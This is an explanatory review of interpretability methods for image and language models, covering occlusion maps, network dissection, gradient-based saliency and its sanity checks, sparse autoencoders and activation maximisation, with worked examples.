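# Explaining image models and language models by the parts of the input they respond to

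## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies what happens inside a trained neural network. A network's inner workings come out of training rather than being designed by hand, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the parts do. One of their oldest methods is to pick out a single internal quantity, a *unit*, and show a person what it responds to. With image networks, a glance is often enough to recognise this. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, examined a network that recognises scenes such as bedrooms and found six units whose most active image regions all show lamps, each unit with its own type of lamp. A person needs no knowledge of neural networks to recognise the lamps in those regions.

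With text, the same display can leave that person unable to tell what a unit responds to. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) describes a neuron in a text network whose value is strongly negative at the beginning of a sentence, near zero in the middle and high at the end. Highlighting its most active word in each of a hundred sentences may give a hundred different words that share only their position in the sentence. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, also contain units of this sort. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists several that respond to the full stop or line break that closes a sentence. The highlighted items look alike in these cases, but only because sentences usually end with punctuation.

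It is therefore an open question how far the practice carries over from images to language models. People want to know two different things, what activates a unit and why the model behaves as it does. Demand for explanations of behaviour has grown. For years the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic mainly tried to break models down completely into interpretable components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now favours work with nearer-term uses in safety, such as tracing the causes of a model's unwanted actions.

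### From pixels to a label, from tokens to the next token

An image enters a network as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. In a convolutional network, the classic design for images, the grid passes through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small filters over the output of the layer below, and each filter produces one number at every position, forming a map called a *channel*. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of a longer article with the same name, describes one such network that detects edges first, then textures, then patterns, then parts of objects. The last layer uses these features to compute a score for each possible label.

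A unit in such a network can be a single neuron at one position or a whole channel, and its *activation* is its numerical output for a given image. A channel preserves the image's spatial layout, so a researcher can overlay its activations on the image as a coarse heat map and extract the regions where the activations are highest.

Before a language model processes text, a program cuts it into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token corresponds to a *one-hot vector*, a list with one entry per vocabulary item, all zero except for a 1 at that token. Multiplying this vector by a learned table selects one row of the table. That row is the token's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the token from then on.

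Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out what comes next in a transformer, the design on which current language models rest. Every position in the text carries a running list of numbers, which starts as the embedding. Each layer adds to the list twice. *Attention* comes first, and it is the only step that moves information between positions. For position $i$ it adds terms of the form

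$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, x_j W,$$

where $x_j$ is the list at position $j$, $W$ is a learned matrix, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which sum to one, set how much position $i$ takes from each earlier position and from itself. A feed-forward step follows and treats each position separately. Each of its neurons computes

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b)$$

and adds $a\, w_{\text{out}}$ to the running list. Here $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are learned lists of weights, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns negative values into zero or nearly zero. The number $a$ is the neuron's activation at that position. After the last layer, another matrix converts the list at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

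Even old language models have many neurons. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) studies a 16-layer model with 4,096 feed-forward neurons per layer, or 65,536 in all. A typical piece of text activates between 10 and 50 percent of the neurons in a layer, so one neuron rarely contributes more than a small part of the layer's output.

Attention is also why highlighted words can mislead. After a few layers, the list at a word's position carries information from all the text before it, and a unit may be responding to any of that. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, found a neuron that is active almost exactly when the *previous* token contains a comma, so highlighting its active tokens leaves that comma unmarked. Geva and colleagues found one that responds to text about television shows,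 and three of the passages that activate it most end at "episode's", "the" and "archived". The topic is in the earlier words, since attention in these models reaches only backwards. *ADAG* (2026), a system that has a language model write descriptions of neurons, includes an explicit reminder of this backward-only reach in its instructions.

In both kinds of network, the *gradient* of an activation with respect to the input is, for each input number, the rate at which the activation would change if that number rose slightly. An image can be changed by following the gradient, since a pixel can become a little redder. For text, the gradient can be taken only with respect to the embeddings, and moving a word's embedding slightly in the direction the gradient indicates doesn't produce a different word unless another word's embedding is there.

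### Why one neuron often has several meanings

So far the natural unit has been the neuron or the channel. Many neurons, however, are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A person shown the inputs that excite such a neuron sees several unrelated kinds mixed together. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to look for recurring patterns in the 25 passages that most excited each of 160 neurons, and the students found 3.6 per neuron on average. That figure somewhat overstates how mixed the passages are, since the patterns can overlap. For example, one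 neuron's passages were about the military and also ended in "base" or "bases".

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network may represent more properties of its data than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each property its own combination of neurons, as long as few of the properties occur at once. Each neuron then takes part in many combinations.

Bricken and colleagues also show that crowding is not the only possible cause. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which is either on or off, and its text contains four equally common patterns, A to D, each of which determines the next token. The training penalty is cross-entropy, the average surprise of the token that actually follows. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has three equally likely options, so the penalty is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx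 0.82$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, there are always two equally likely options. The penalty falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favors a neuron that responds to two patterns.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to take the mixture apart. It rewrites the model's internal state $h$ as a sum of a few directions out of a long list. In one line, training minimises

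$$\lVert h - (b + Dz) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1, \qquad z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W(h-b)+c).$$

The columns of $D$ are the directions, or *SAE latents*, and $z$ holds their activations, with ReLU setting negative values to zero. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing $h$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises activity, so that most entries of $z$ stay at zero. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion recorded states, and focused on a run with 4,096 latents. Many of those latents had one clear theme, while the neurons had several. The method also supplies units for the running list of numbers at each position, which has no neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that there is little reason to expect single entries in this list to correspond to anything meaningful.

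The equation rewards accurate copying of the input and few active latents, but nothing in it refers to meaning. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, therefore treats whether an autoencoder recovers the structure a researcher is looking for as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

Some researchers doubt that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are necessary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that flaws in InceptionV1's architecture, rather than superposition, explain neurons like the one that responds to both cats and cars. After ordinary improvements to the design, with size and training data unchanged, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. The essay makes a similar claim for most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and presents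 all of this as a working hypothesis. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) provides separate support for text models. SAE latents are usually easier to name than neurons, but it isn't settled that either is the right unit, and the same methods are used to display both.

### Three ways of showing what a unit responds to

*Attribution* takes one given input and scores each part by how much it contributed to an activation or to the model's output. The simplest version for text deletes a token and measures the change. Attribution differs from highlighting the places where a unit is active, although the two can look identical on the page. For a lamp unit they nearly coincide, since the region where the channel is active is roughly the region that caused the activation. For the comma neuron they differ, because the activation is on one token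 and attribution should point to the token before it.

A researcher can also run a large collection of inputs through the network and keep the ones on which the unit is most active, called its *top examples*. Geva and colleagues did this with every sentence in their model's training text, cut off after each successive word. Top examples are easy to read because they are real photographs or sentences, but they are limited to what the collection contains.

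*Activation maximisation* constructs an input that makes the unit as active as possible, instead of selecting one from a collection. For images, the procedure starts from random noise and follows the gradient, changing every pixel a little at each step. *Feature Visualization* (2017) argues that the extra work is worthwhile because a constructed image can separate what causes the activation from what merely tends to appear alongside it in photographs. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, describes the counterpart for language models as a search for token sequences that strongly activate the unit. This method searches instead of following a gradient because tokens cannot be changed in small steps.

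### What an explanation lets a person do

None of the three displays is an explanation by itself. A person, or more recently another language model, still has to look at the marked words or the generated picture and say what they have in common. The value of that statement depends on what it lets someone do, and we can judge it by three standards: *naming* what excites the unit, *predicting* the unit's activation on new inputs, and predicting and *changing* what the model does.

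Naming is the easiest requirement to meet, but also the easiest to get wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on pets. Of six test images, it is active on a dog, a cat and another dog, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Someone who sees only the first three images could call it an "animal" neuron, because they wouldn't see the three animals on which it is inactive. The name "dog" is too narrow, because the neuron is also active on the cat. To count both kinds of error, a score can divide the number of images that fit the name *and* activate the neuron by the number that do at least one of these. This score is 0.5 for "animal", 0.67 for "dog" and a perfect 1 for "pet".

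Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that an explanation should approximate the whole function from input to activation, including inputs that produce no activation. This is the standard of predicting, which researchers can test mechanically. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which studies a transformer that allows only a few neurons to be active at a time, runs such a test on 100 randomly chosen neurons. The language model GPT-4o-mini describes each neuron from its top examples. Then, using only the description, it sorts 20 new texts into ten that activate the neuron and ten that do not. The descriptions scored 0.866, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The test is fair but not severe, because a random text that does not activate the neuron is usually easy to rule out. Lamsiyah and colleagues class success on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate evidence for a description, and reserve the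 stronger grade for tests that include near misses.

A description can pass such a test without covering what the unit does to the output. Some units are easier to understand by their effect on the output. Gurnee and colleagues identified a neuron by its output weights: it lowers the probability that the next token is a number between 1700 and 2050, that is, a year. *ADAG* therefore describes a neuron in two ways, by the text that activates it and by the continuations it promotes or suppresses. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) scores descriptions on how well they capture both a unit's inputs and its effect on the output, and found that combining input-based and output-based methods did best on both measures.

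The standard of changing requires an intervention. The blog post *we found an neuron in gpt 2* reports a small one on GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI. Given a text that ends "I climbed up the apple tree and picked", the model predicts "an"; with "lemon" in place of "apple", it predicts "a". Running the lemon text with only one neuron set to its activation on the apple text restored half of the difference in score between "an" and "a". The neuron's top examples highlight words that come before "an". As with the sentence-end neuron, these words have little else in common, but here the neuron's effect on the output explains the pattern.

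Even a successful intervention can mislead about how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer by sending a signal through a normally dormant component. Conversely, removing a unit that the model does use may change nothing if the model has redundant pathways.

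## Finding the image regions that drive a unit

A convolutional unit's activation depends only on a limited square of the image, called its *receptive field*. The network's architecture determines the size of the square. In the scene network with the six lamp units, a first-layer filter covers 11 by 11 pixels and moves four pixels at a time. A pooling step then keeps the largest value in each 3 by 3 block of neighbouring outputs, so a unit after pooling depends on a square 11 + 4 + 4 = 19 pixels wide. Each further layer widens the square, which reaches 195 pixels after the fifth and last convolutional layer. Input images for networks of this kind are only about 224 pixels wide, so a late unit's receptive field excludes very little of the image, and researchers have to find the important region by experiment.

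### Covering the image patch by patch

The most direct experiment is to cover part of the image and see whether the activation falls. Zhou and colleagues ran 200,000 images, roughly half of them scenes and half single objects, through the network and kept the images on which each unit was most active. They then made many copies of each of these images and pasted an 11 by 11 patch of random pixels onto each copy. The patch moved three pixels from one copy to the next, across and down, so one image gave about 5,000 copies. The network processed all of them. If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on the original image and $a(x_p)$ its activation with the patch at position $p$, the quantity of interest is

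$$d(p) = a(x) - a(x_p).$$

Laid out by position, these differences form a *discrepancy map* of the image.

In this example with invented numbers, a lamp unit has an activation of 10.0 on a photograph of a bedside table, and we cover nine patches instead of 5,000. Each cell gives the activation after covering that patch, with the drop in brackets.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 9.8 (0.2) | 3.0 (7.0) | 9.9 (0.1) |
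| Centre | 9.9 (0.1) | 5.5 (4.5) | 10.0 (0.0) |
| Bottom | 10.0 (0.0) | 9.0 (1.0) | 10.4 (−0.4) |

The lampshade is at the top middle and the stem is below it, and these two patches account for nearly all of the change. Covering the bottom right corner raises the activation slightly, so something there was lowering it. The drops add up to 12.5, which is more than the activation, so they aren't shares of a total. The unit responds partly to the shade and stem together, and covering either one removes that part of the response. If the photograph instead contained two features and either was enough on its own, covering one at a time would change almost nothing, and the map would be nearly blank.

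Each map describes only one photograph, so to describe the unit, Zhou and colleagues centred each map on the place where the unit was most active and then averaged the maps. Suppose a second photograph gives drops of 6.0 for the shade, 5.5 for the stem and 3.0 for a picture frame to the left of the shade. The averages over the two photographs are 6.5 for the shade, 5.0 for the stem and only 1.6 for the frame's position. The average for the frame's position shrinks further as more photographs without a frame are added.

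The measured fields are smaller than the architecture allows, and the gap grows with depth. After the first layer the measured width is 17.8 pixels out of a possible 19. After the fourth it is 60 out of 131, and after the fifth it is 72 out of 195, which is about a seventh of the available area. Cropped image regions are easy to interpret largely because the part of the photograph that drives a unit is usually compact and in one place.

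Random pixels were chosen to reduce a problem with the plain grey square used in earlier work. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) explain in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that convolutional networks are very sensitive to edges, so a uniform square can add a feature of its own. Random pixels make this less likely but don't rule it out. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, still lists occlusion among the methods that can give implausible explanations, because a partly covered photograph is unlike anything in ordinary data.

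### Naming the regions, by hand and by program

Zhou and colleagues showed online workers the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit. The workers named the common theme, marked the regions that didn't fit, and assigned the theme to one of six types: simple elements and colours, textures, surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. In every layer, about 60 percent of the units had a theme that fitted more than three quarters of their regions. Among these units, colours and simple elements were more common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the later ones. Of the 256 units after the fifth layer, 141 detected objects, including 15 for buildings and nine for people. A network with the same design but trained to recognise single objects had more units for object parts, and 15 for dogs.

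The scene network learned to detect objects without any object labels. The kinds of object it detected correlated more strongly with those that best distinguish scenes (0.84) than with those that occur most often in photographs (0.54).

Naming units by hand is slow, and the names are hard to compare across networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had a program do it. The program needs a collection of images in which every pixel already has labels such as "lamp", "leg", "wood" or "red". It runs all the images through the network and finds, for each unit $k$, the threshold $T_k$ that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5 percent of positions. It then enlarges the unit's coarse activation map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. Call the marked region $M_k(x)$ and the region with label $c$ $L_c(x)$. The score is

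$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|},$$

which is the measure from the "pet" neuron example, counted in pixels instead of images. (IoU stands for intersection over union.) If a unit marks 100 pixels, the lamp label covers 300 and they share 60, the score is 60/340, or about 0.18. The unit takes the name of its best-scoring label, provided the score is above 0.04.

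That cut-off is less lenient than it looks, because the threshold makes high scores impossible for common things. A unit can mark only 0.5 percent of all positions, so if sky fills 5 percent of the pixels, even a perfect sky unit scores about 0.1. A unit with a low score can also be a good detector. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), describes a unit that scores only 0.09 for overlap with aeroplanes. A simple threshold on its activation still separates aeroplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

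The 2017 study also had people check the names. Raters saw 15 highlighted images for each unit and said whether a phrase described most of them. For each layer, the table shows the share of units for which raters agreed with the name a person had written. For those units only, it also shows how often raters accepted a human-written name and how often they accepted the program's name.

| Layer | Units with an agreed name | Human name accepted | Program's name accepted |
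|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 91% | 71% |

People didn't agree on a name for about a quarter of the units in the easiest layer and half in the hardest. The program does worst in the first layer, where its colour and texture labels fit few of the patterns that units detect. It can't give a unit a name that is missing from its labels, even one that would be obvious to a person.

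Bau and colleagues also tested whether a single channel is a sensible unit. They replaced the 256 channels of the fifth layer with 256 random mixtures, using a rotation that the next layer can undo exactly. The rotated network classifies images just as well, but it has 80 percent fewer distinct labels that match a unit. If all directions were equally meaningful, the rotation would have made no difference, so single channels are better units than arbitrary directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the longer version of the study, draws the same conclusion.

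An overlap score shows what a unit responds to but not whether the network uses it. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues tested whether a network uses particular units by switching them off in VGG-16, a convolutional network that has 512 units in its last convolutional layer and whose task was to sort images into 365 kinds of scene. They forced chosen units to output zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell ski resorts from everything else.

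- With all units working, accuracy was 81.4 percent, where guessing gives 50.
- Without the four most important units, which detect snow, mountains, houses and trees, it fell to 64.0 percent.
- Without the 20 most important units it fell to 53.5 percent, while accuracy over all 365 scenes hardly moved, from 53.3 to 52.6 percent.
- With *only* those 20 units left and the other 492 off, it was still 77.7 percent.

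The pattern held across classes. Removing each class's own top 20 units reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0 percent on average. The researchers ranked units on training images and measured the loss of accuracy on new ones, so the result isn't an artefact of picking units that happened to matter for a few photographs. It shows convincingly that a small group of units accounts for most of the network's ability to recognise a class. The accuracies don't depend on the names given to the units, but the names let us see that the units that matter for ski resorts are the ones a person would have guessed.

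### Tracing an activation back to the pixels

Occlusion needs thousands of runs for each image, while a backward method needs only one run forward and one back. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) built such a method, the *deconvolutional network* or deconvnet. After an ordinary forward run, they keep the one activation they want to explain, set all others in that layer to zero, and work back towards the image, reversing three operations at each layer. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in a block and discards its position, so they record the positions during the forward run and use them to put the values back. They then set negative values to zero, and finally apply the layer's filters, flipped vertically and horizontally. The result is a pattern of pixels that resembles a fragment of the original image.

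Projections can correct a wrong impression from top examples. The top examples for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, because a viewer tends to look at the objects in the foreground. The projections showed that the channel was responding to the grass behind them.

The plain *gradient map*, which other researchers proposed a month later, is the gradient of an activation or a class score with respect to every pixel, drawn as an image. It differs from the deconvnet mainly in its treatment of the ReLU, the function that turns negative values into zero. Let $y$ be the input to a ReLU on the way up through the network, and $R$ the signal that reaches the ReLU on the way back down.

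- The gradient passes $R$ on if $y > 0$, that is, if the ReLU was active on this image.
- The deconvnet passes $R$ on if $R > 0$, whether or not the ReLU was active.
- *Guided backpropagation* passes $R$ on only if both are positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it for a network without max-pooling, where the deconvnet had no recorded positions to use and gave no recognisable structure for the higher layers.

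Four ReLUs with invented values show what this does:

| $y$ (on the way up) | $R$ (on the way down) | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the ReLU was active and lowered the unit's activation. Of the three methods, only the gradient preserves this information. In the second row, the ReLU contributed nothing on this image, but the deconvnet passes a signal through it anyway. Only the gradient column is a derivative. However, gradient maps tend to look like coloured noise, while guided backpropagation gives crisp outlines of eyes, beaks and fur, which explains much of its popularity.

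Zeiler and Fergus checked their projections by sliding a grey square over the image. When the square covered the region shown in the projection, the channel's activity dropped sharply. They also recorded the probability of the correct class for each position of the square, and the region that most affected this probability was not always the one that most affected the channel. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer channel responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability depended most on the wheel. In another photograph, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, but the classification depended on the dog. The region that excites even the strongest channel can therefore differ from the region that most affects the classification.

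Finding the regions that drive the network's final answer, rather than a single unit, requires altering the image and observing how the answer changes. Zhou and colleagues deleted labelled objects from photographs one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network misclassified the scene. In bedroom photographs, the bed remained in 87 percent of cases, a wall in 28 percent and a window in 21 percent.

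### Checking that a map depends on the network

A saliency map that outlines a bird may not explain why a network answered "bird", because a program that merely finds edges would draw the same outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this problem. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the last to the first, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The second trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it memorises its training images but does no better than guessing on new ones, and compares its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

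The plain gradient passed, and so did GradCAM, a coarser map that adds up the channels of the last convolutional layer, each weighted by its average gradient for the class. Guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed the weight test, because their maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network was random. Two other methods had mixed results. *Gradient times input* multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and *integrated gradients* averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the difference between them. Their maps still showed the shape of the bird after many layers had become random, but the signs were scrambled, and when the comparison included signs, the maps had almost no similarity to the originals as soon as the top layers changed. The shape survives because both methods multiply by the image, so the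 map is zero wherever a pixel is zero, whatever the network does.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved why guided backpropagation behaves this way. They analysed a network with one convolutional layer and random weights. On any small patch of the image, about half of the filters are active, and these point roughly towards the patch. Guided backpropagation discards the inactive filters and every negative signal from above, so the remaining filters all get positive weights. The sum of many such random filters points, on average, along the patch itself, and the method therefore redraws the image. With the plain gradient, the signals from above have both signs, so the filters cancel and the map is noise, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing. The effect is strong when the filters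 are small. About a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels with three colours should be enough for a close copy. The deconvnet also redraws the image once the network contains max-pooling, because the positions recorded during pooling mostly belong to active filters.

Trained networks redraw less of the image because their convolutional layers filter out patches such as plain background. The choice of class still makes hardly any difference to the deconvnet and guided maps. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 images, and the gradient maps differed far more than the maps from the other two methods. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network called it a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the deconvnet and guided maps barely changed.

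Defenders of these methods have criticised the test more than the theory. Yona and Greenfeld (*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2021) point out that the test photographs usually contain one centred object, which any map, good or bad, will highlight. They built images from two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects before training on such pairs and only the espresso afterwards. The evidence consists of example maps, but it shows that learning can change what guided backpropagation highlights.

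Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, make two further objections. First, a map of pure noise gets the best possible score in the weight test, since two samples of noise never resemble each other, so the test rewards noisy methods such as the plain gradient. Second, randomising only the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues covered image regions in the order the maps ranked them, guided backpropagation predicted the effect on the output substantially better than the gradient or integrated gradients did.

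These objections are good reasons not to rank methods by the weight test, but guided backpropagation still doesn't explain why a network gave a particular answer. The point about intact lower layers doesn't apply once every layer is random, and guided maps look the same even then. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) attributes the fault to altered backward rules, and finds that it doesn't affect methods that use the true gradient or that, like occlusion, only compare inputs with outputs. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that every method it tested with unmodified gradients was sensitive to random weights. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025), a reply by Zheng, Sang and Xu, extends Nie's proof to a wider family of altered rules. It suggests reading such maps as the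 part of the input that the network uses, not as a score for each pixel. That seems the fairest account of the evidence. Such a map can show that the baboon has dropped out, but not why the answer was "panda" rather than "busby".

### Region maps for vision transformers in 2025 and 2026

Most of this work concerns convolutional networks, but many current vision models are transformers. A *vision transformer* cuts the image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. Attention can move information between any two patches, so a unit's receptive field can cover the whole image after a single layer. The units studied are also different, now usually SAE latents rather than channels. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, trains sparse autoencoders on the internal states of two widely used models, CLIP and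 DINOv2. A user marks a patch in one image, and the system retrieves similar regions from other images.

Anyone reading a display of this kind assumes that the patch where a latent is active shows what the latent is about. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, tested this assumption on CLIP. One latent, which they call "despair", was most active on a patch of empty floor, but attribution traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. In each layer, they examined the first 100 latents and counted those whose most active patches lay away from the patches that caused the activation. There were few before layer 9, and the number peaked at about 14 percent in layer 22, though this percentage is rough because they judged the cases by eye. The results suggest that simple highlighting still works for most latents in CLIP and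 fails mainly for abstract ones in the late layers, such as "three" or "knight in armour".

Researchers compared attribution maps with highlighting maps by starting from a blank image and restoring the original patches one by one, in the order each map gave. The latent's activation recovered much faster in the attribution order, and attribution was slightly better even for well-behaved latents. The best attribution method was AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to attention. Older versions of layer-wise relevance propagation do well in tests that cover or restore parts of an image but badly in tests that randomise the model's weights, so AttnLRP's success here doesn't show that it would pass a weight-randomisation test.

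Researchers still use the weight test on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a vision transformer built so that each patch's contribution to the classification can be read off directly, and reports that the model's maps change substantially when its weights are randomized. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many known failures to choices that papers leave unstated, such as what counts as a blank input or how the backward rule differs from the gradient, and recommends that researchers report these choices.

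A correct attribution map can still leave a person with little understanding of the model. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on explaining vision models, Fel (2024) tested attribution maps with users. The maps were enough to reveal a simple bias but did little to help users understand a model in complex cases. One explanation Fel considers is that a map shows *where* the important region is but not *what* the model detects there. If a map highlights a dog's head, the model could be detecting the ears, the fur or the whole animal.

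*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) studies latents at the class token, an extra position in the transformer that represents the whole image and so has no location in it to highlight. The method uses gradients to find the active patch latents that contribute to a class-token latent, then combines their directions. It shifts the image's internal state along the combined direction and turns the altered state back into a picture, which a person can compare with the picture from before the change. The patch latents that support a single class-token latent can differ in where they are active and in what changes when the method alters them, so one heat map for the class-token latent may merge several distinct contributions.

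## Generating images that excite a unit

A region map shows where a unit's activation comes from, but not what the unit detects there. Activation maximisation addresses this by using the unit's gradient to construct an image, without any photograph. In principle, anything a person can recognise in the image is there because it raised the activation.

If $a(x)$ is the unit's activation on an image $x$, the method looks for

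$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x).$$

No formula gives this image directly, so the search starts from random noise and repeats the step

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \gamma\, \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $\gamma$ sets the size of the step. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours gives the search 150,528 numbers to adjust. Carloni (2025), in *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, ran 2,000 steps per image, by which point there was little left to gain.

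The search can target a neuron at one position, a whole channel or the score for a class. For a class, *Feature Visualization* reports that maximising the score before the network converts it into a probability gives better pictures. The usual explanation is that a probability also rises when the scores for other classes fall, so the search can make "dog" more probable by removing evidence for cats instead of adding evidence for dogs.

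### Why plain ascent produces noise

Without further restrictions, the search produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns that strongly excite the unit. Carloni's explanation is that a great many images excite the unit and very few of them look like anything. The following example, with invented numbers, illustrates how such patterns could have a large effect. If the activation changes by 0.01 for each unit of change in any one of the image's 150,528 numbers, moving every number by 0.05 in the direction that increases the activation raises it by about 75. A lamp in a photograph might raise it by 10.

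The network's design also adds a regular pattern to the image. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 0 to 2, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 6, so pixel 2 affects two outputs and pixel 3 only one. In two dimensions, some pixels affect four outputs and their neighbours one or two. The gradient therefore tends to be larger at regularly spaced pixels, and following it produces a fine grid in the image. *Feature Visualization* describes such filters and pooling as an important part of the cause but says that nobody fully understands the noise. The patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them.

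### Suppressing the noise

One remedy is to subtract a penalty $r(x)$ for noisy images and maximise $a(x) - \lambda\, r(x)$ instead. A common choice is *total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$r(x) = \sum_{i,j} |x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j}| + |x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j}|.$$

A row of six pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5. A row with a single edge (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) has a total variation of 1, and a uniform row has 0. Penalizing total variation therefore suppresses noise the most, but it also discourages real edges and fine textures such as fur. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect and the same drawback. *SALVE* (2025) combines a total variation penalty with a penalty on large pixel values to generate images that excite the SAE latents of an image network.

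With *jitter*, the program shifts the image by a random number of pixels before each step, and often rotates and rescales it slightly. A fine grid excites the unit only if it lines up with the filters, and a shift of one pixel can break that alignment. A lamp still excites a lamp unit after moving a few pixels, so the changes that build up a lamp accumulate over many steps, while those that build up the grid tend to cancel. At each of 2,560 steps, the recipe in *Feature Visualization* shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5 percent, rotates it by up to 5 degrees and shifts it again by up to 8 pixels. *Probing the Probes* (2025) still uses this approach, because simple ascent towards a direction in a network's internal state produced high-frequency artefacts.

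The recipe also represents the image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations to fine ripples, and the program adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels. It scales them so that fine ripples have no advantage over broad gradations, and it treats colours in a similar way. This produces better images faster, but it isn't clear whether it only speeds up the search or also steers it towards a different kind of image.

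The strongest remedy is a *learned prior*, a second network trained to generate realistic images from a short list of numbers. The search adjusts only those numbers. The resulting pictures look the most like photographs, but a viewer can no longer tell which details come from the unit and which from the generator. For example, if the generator produces only lamps on tables, the picture will include a table whether or not the unit responds to tables.

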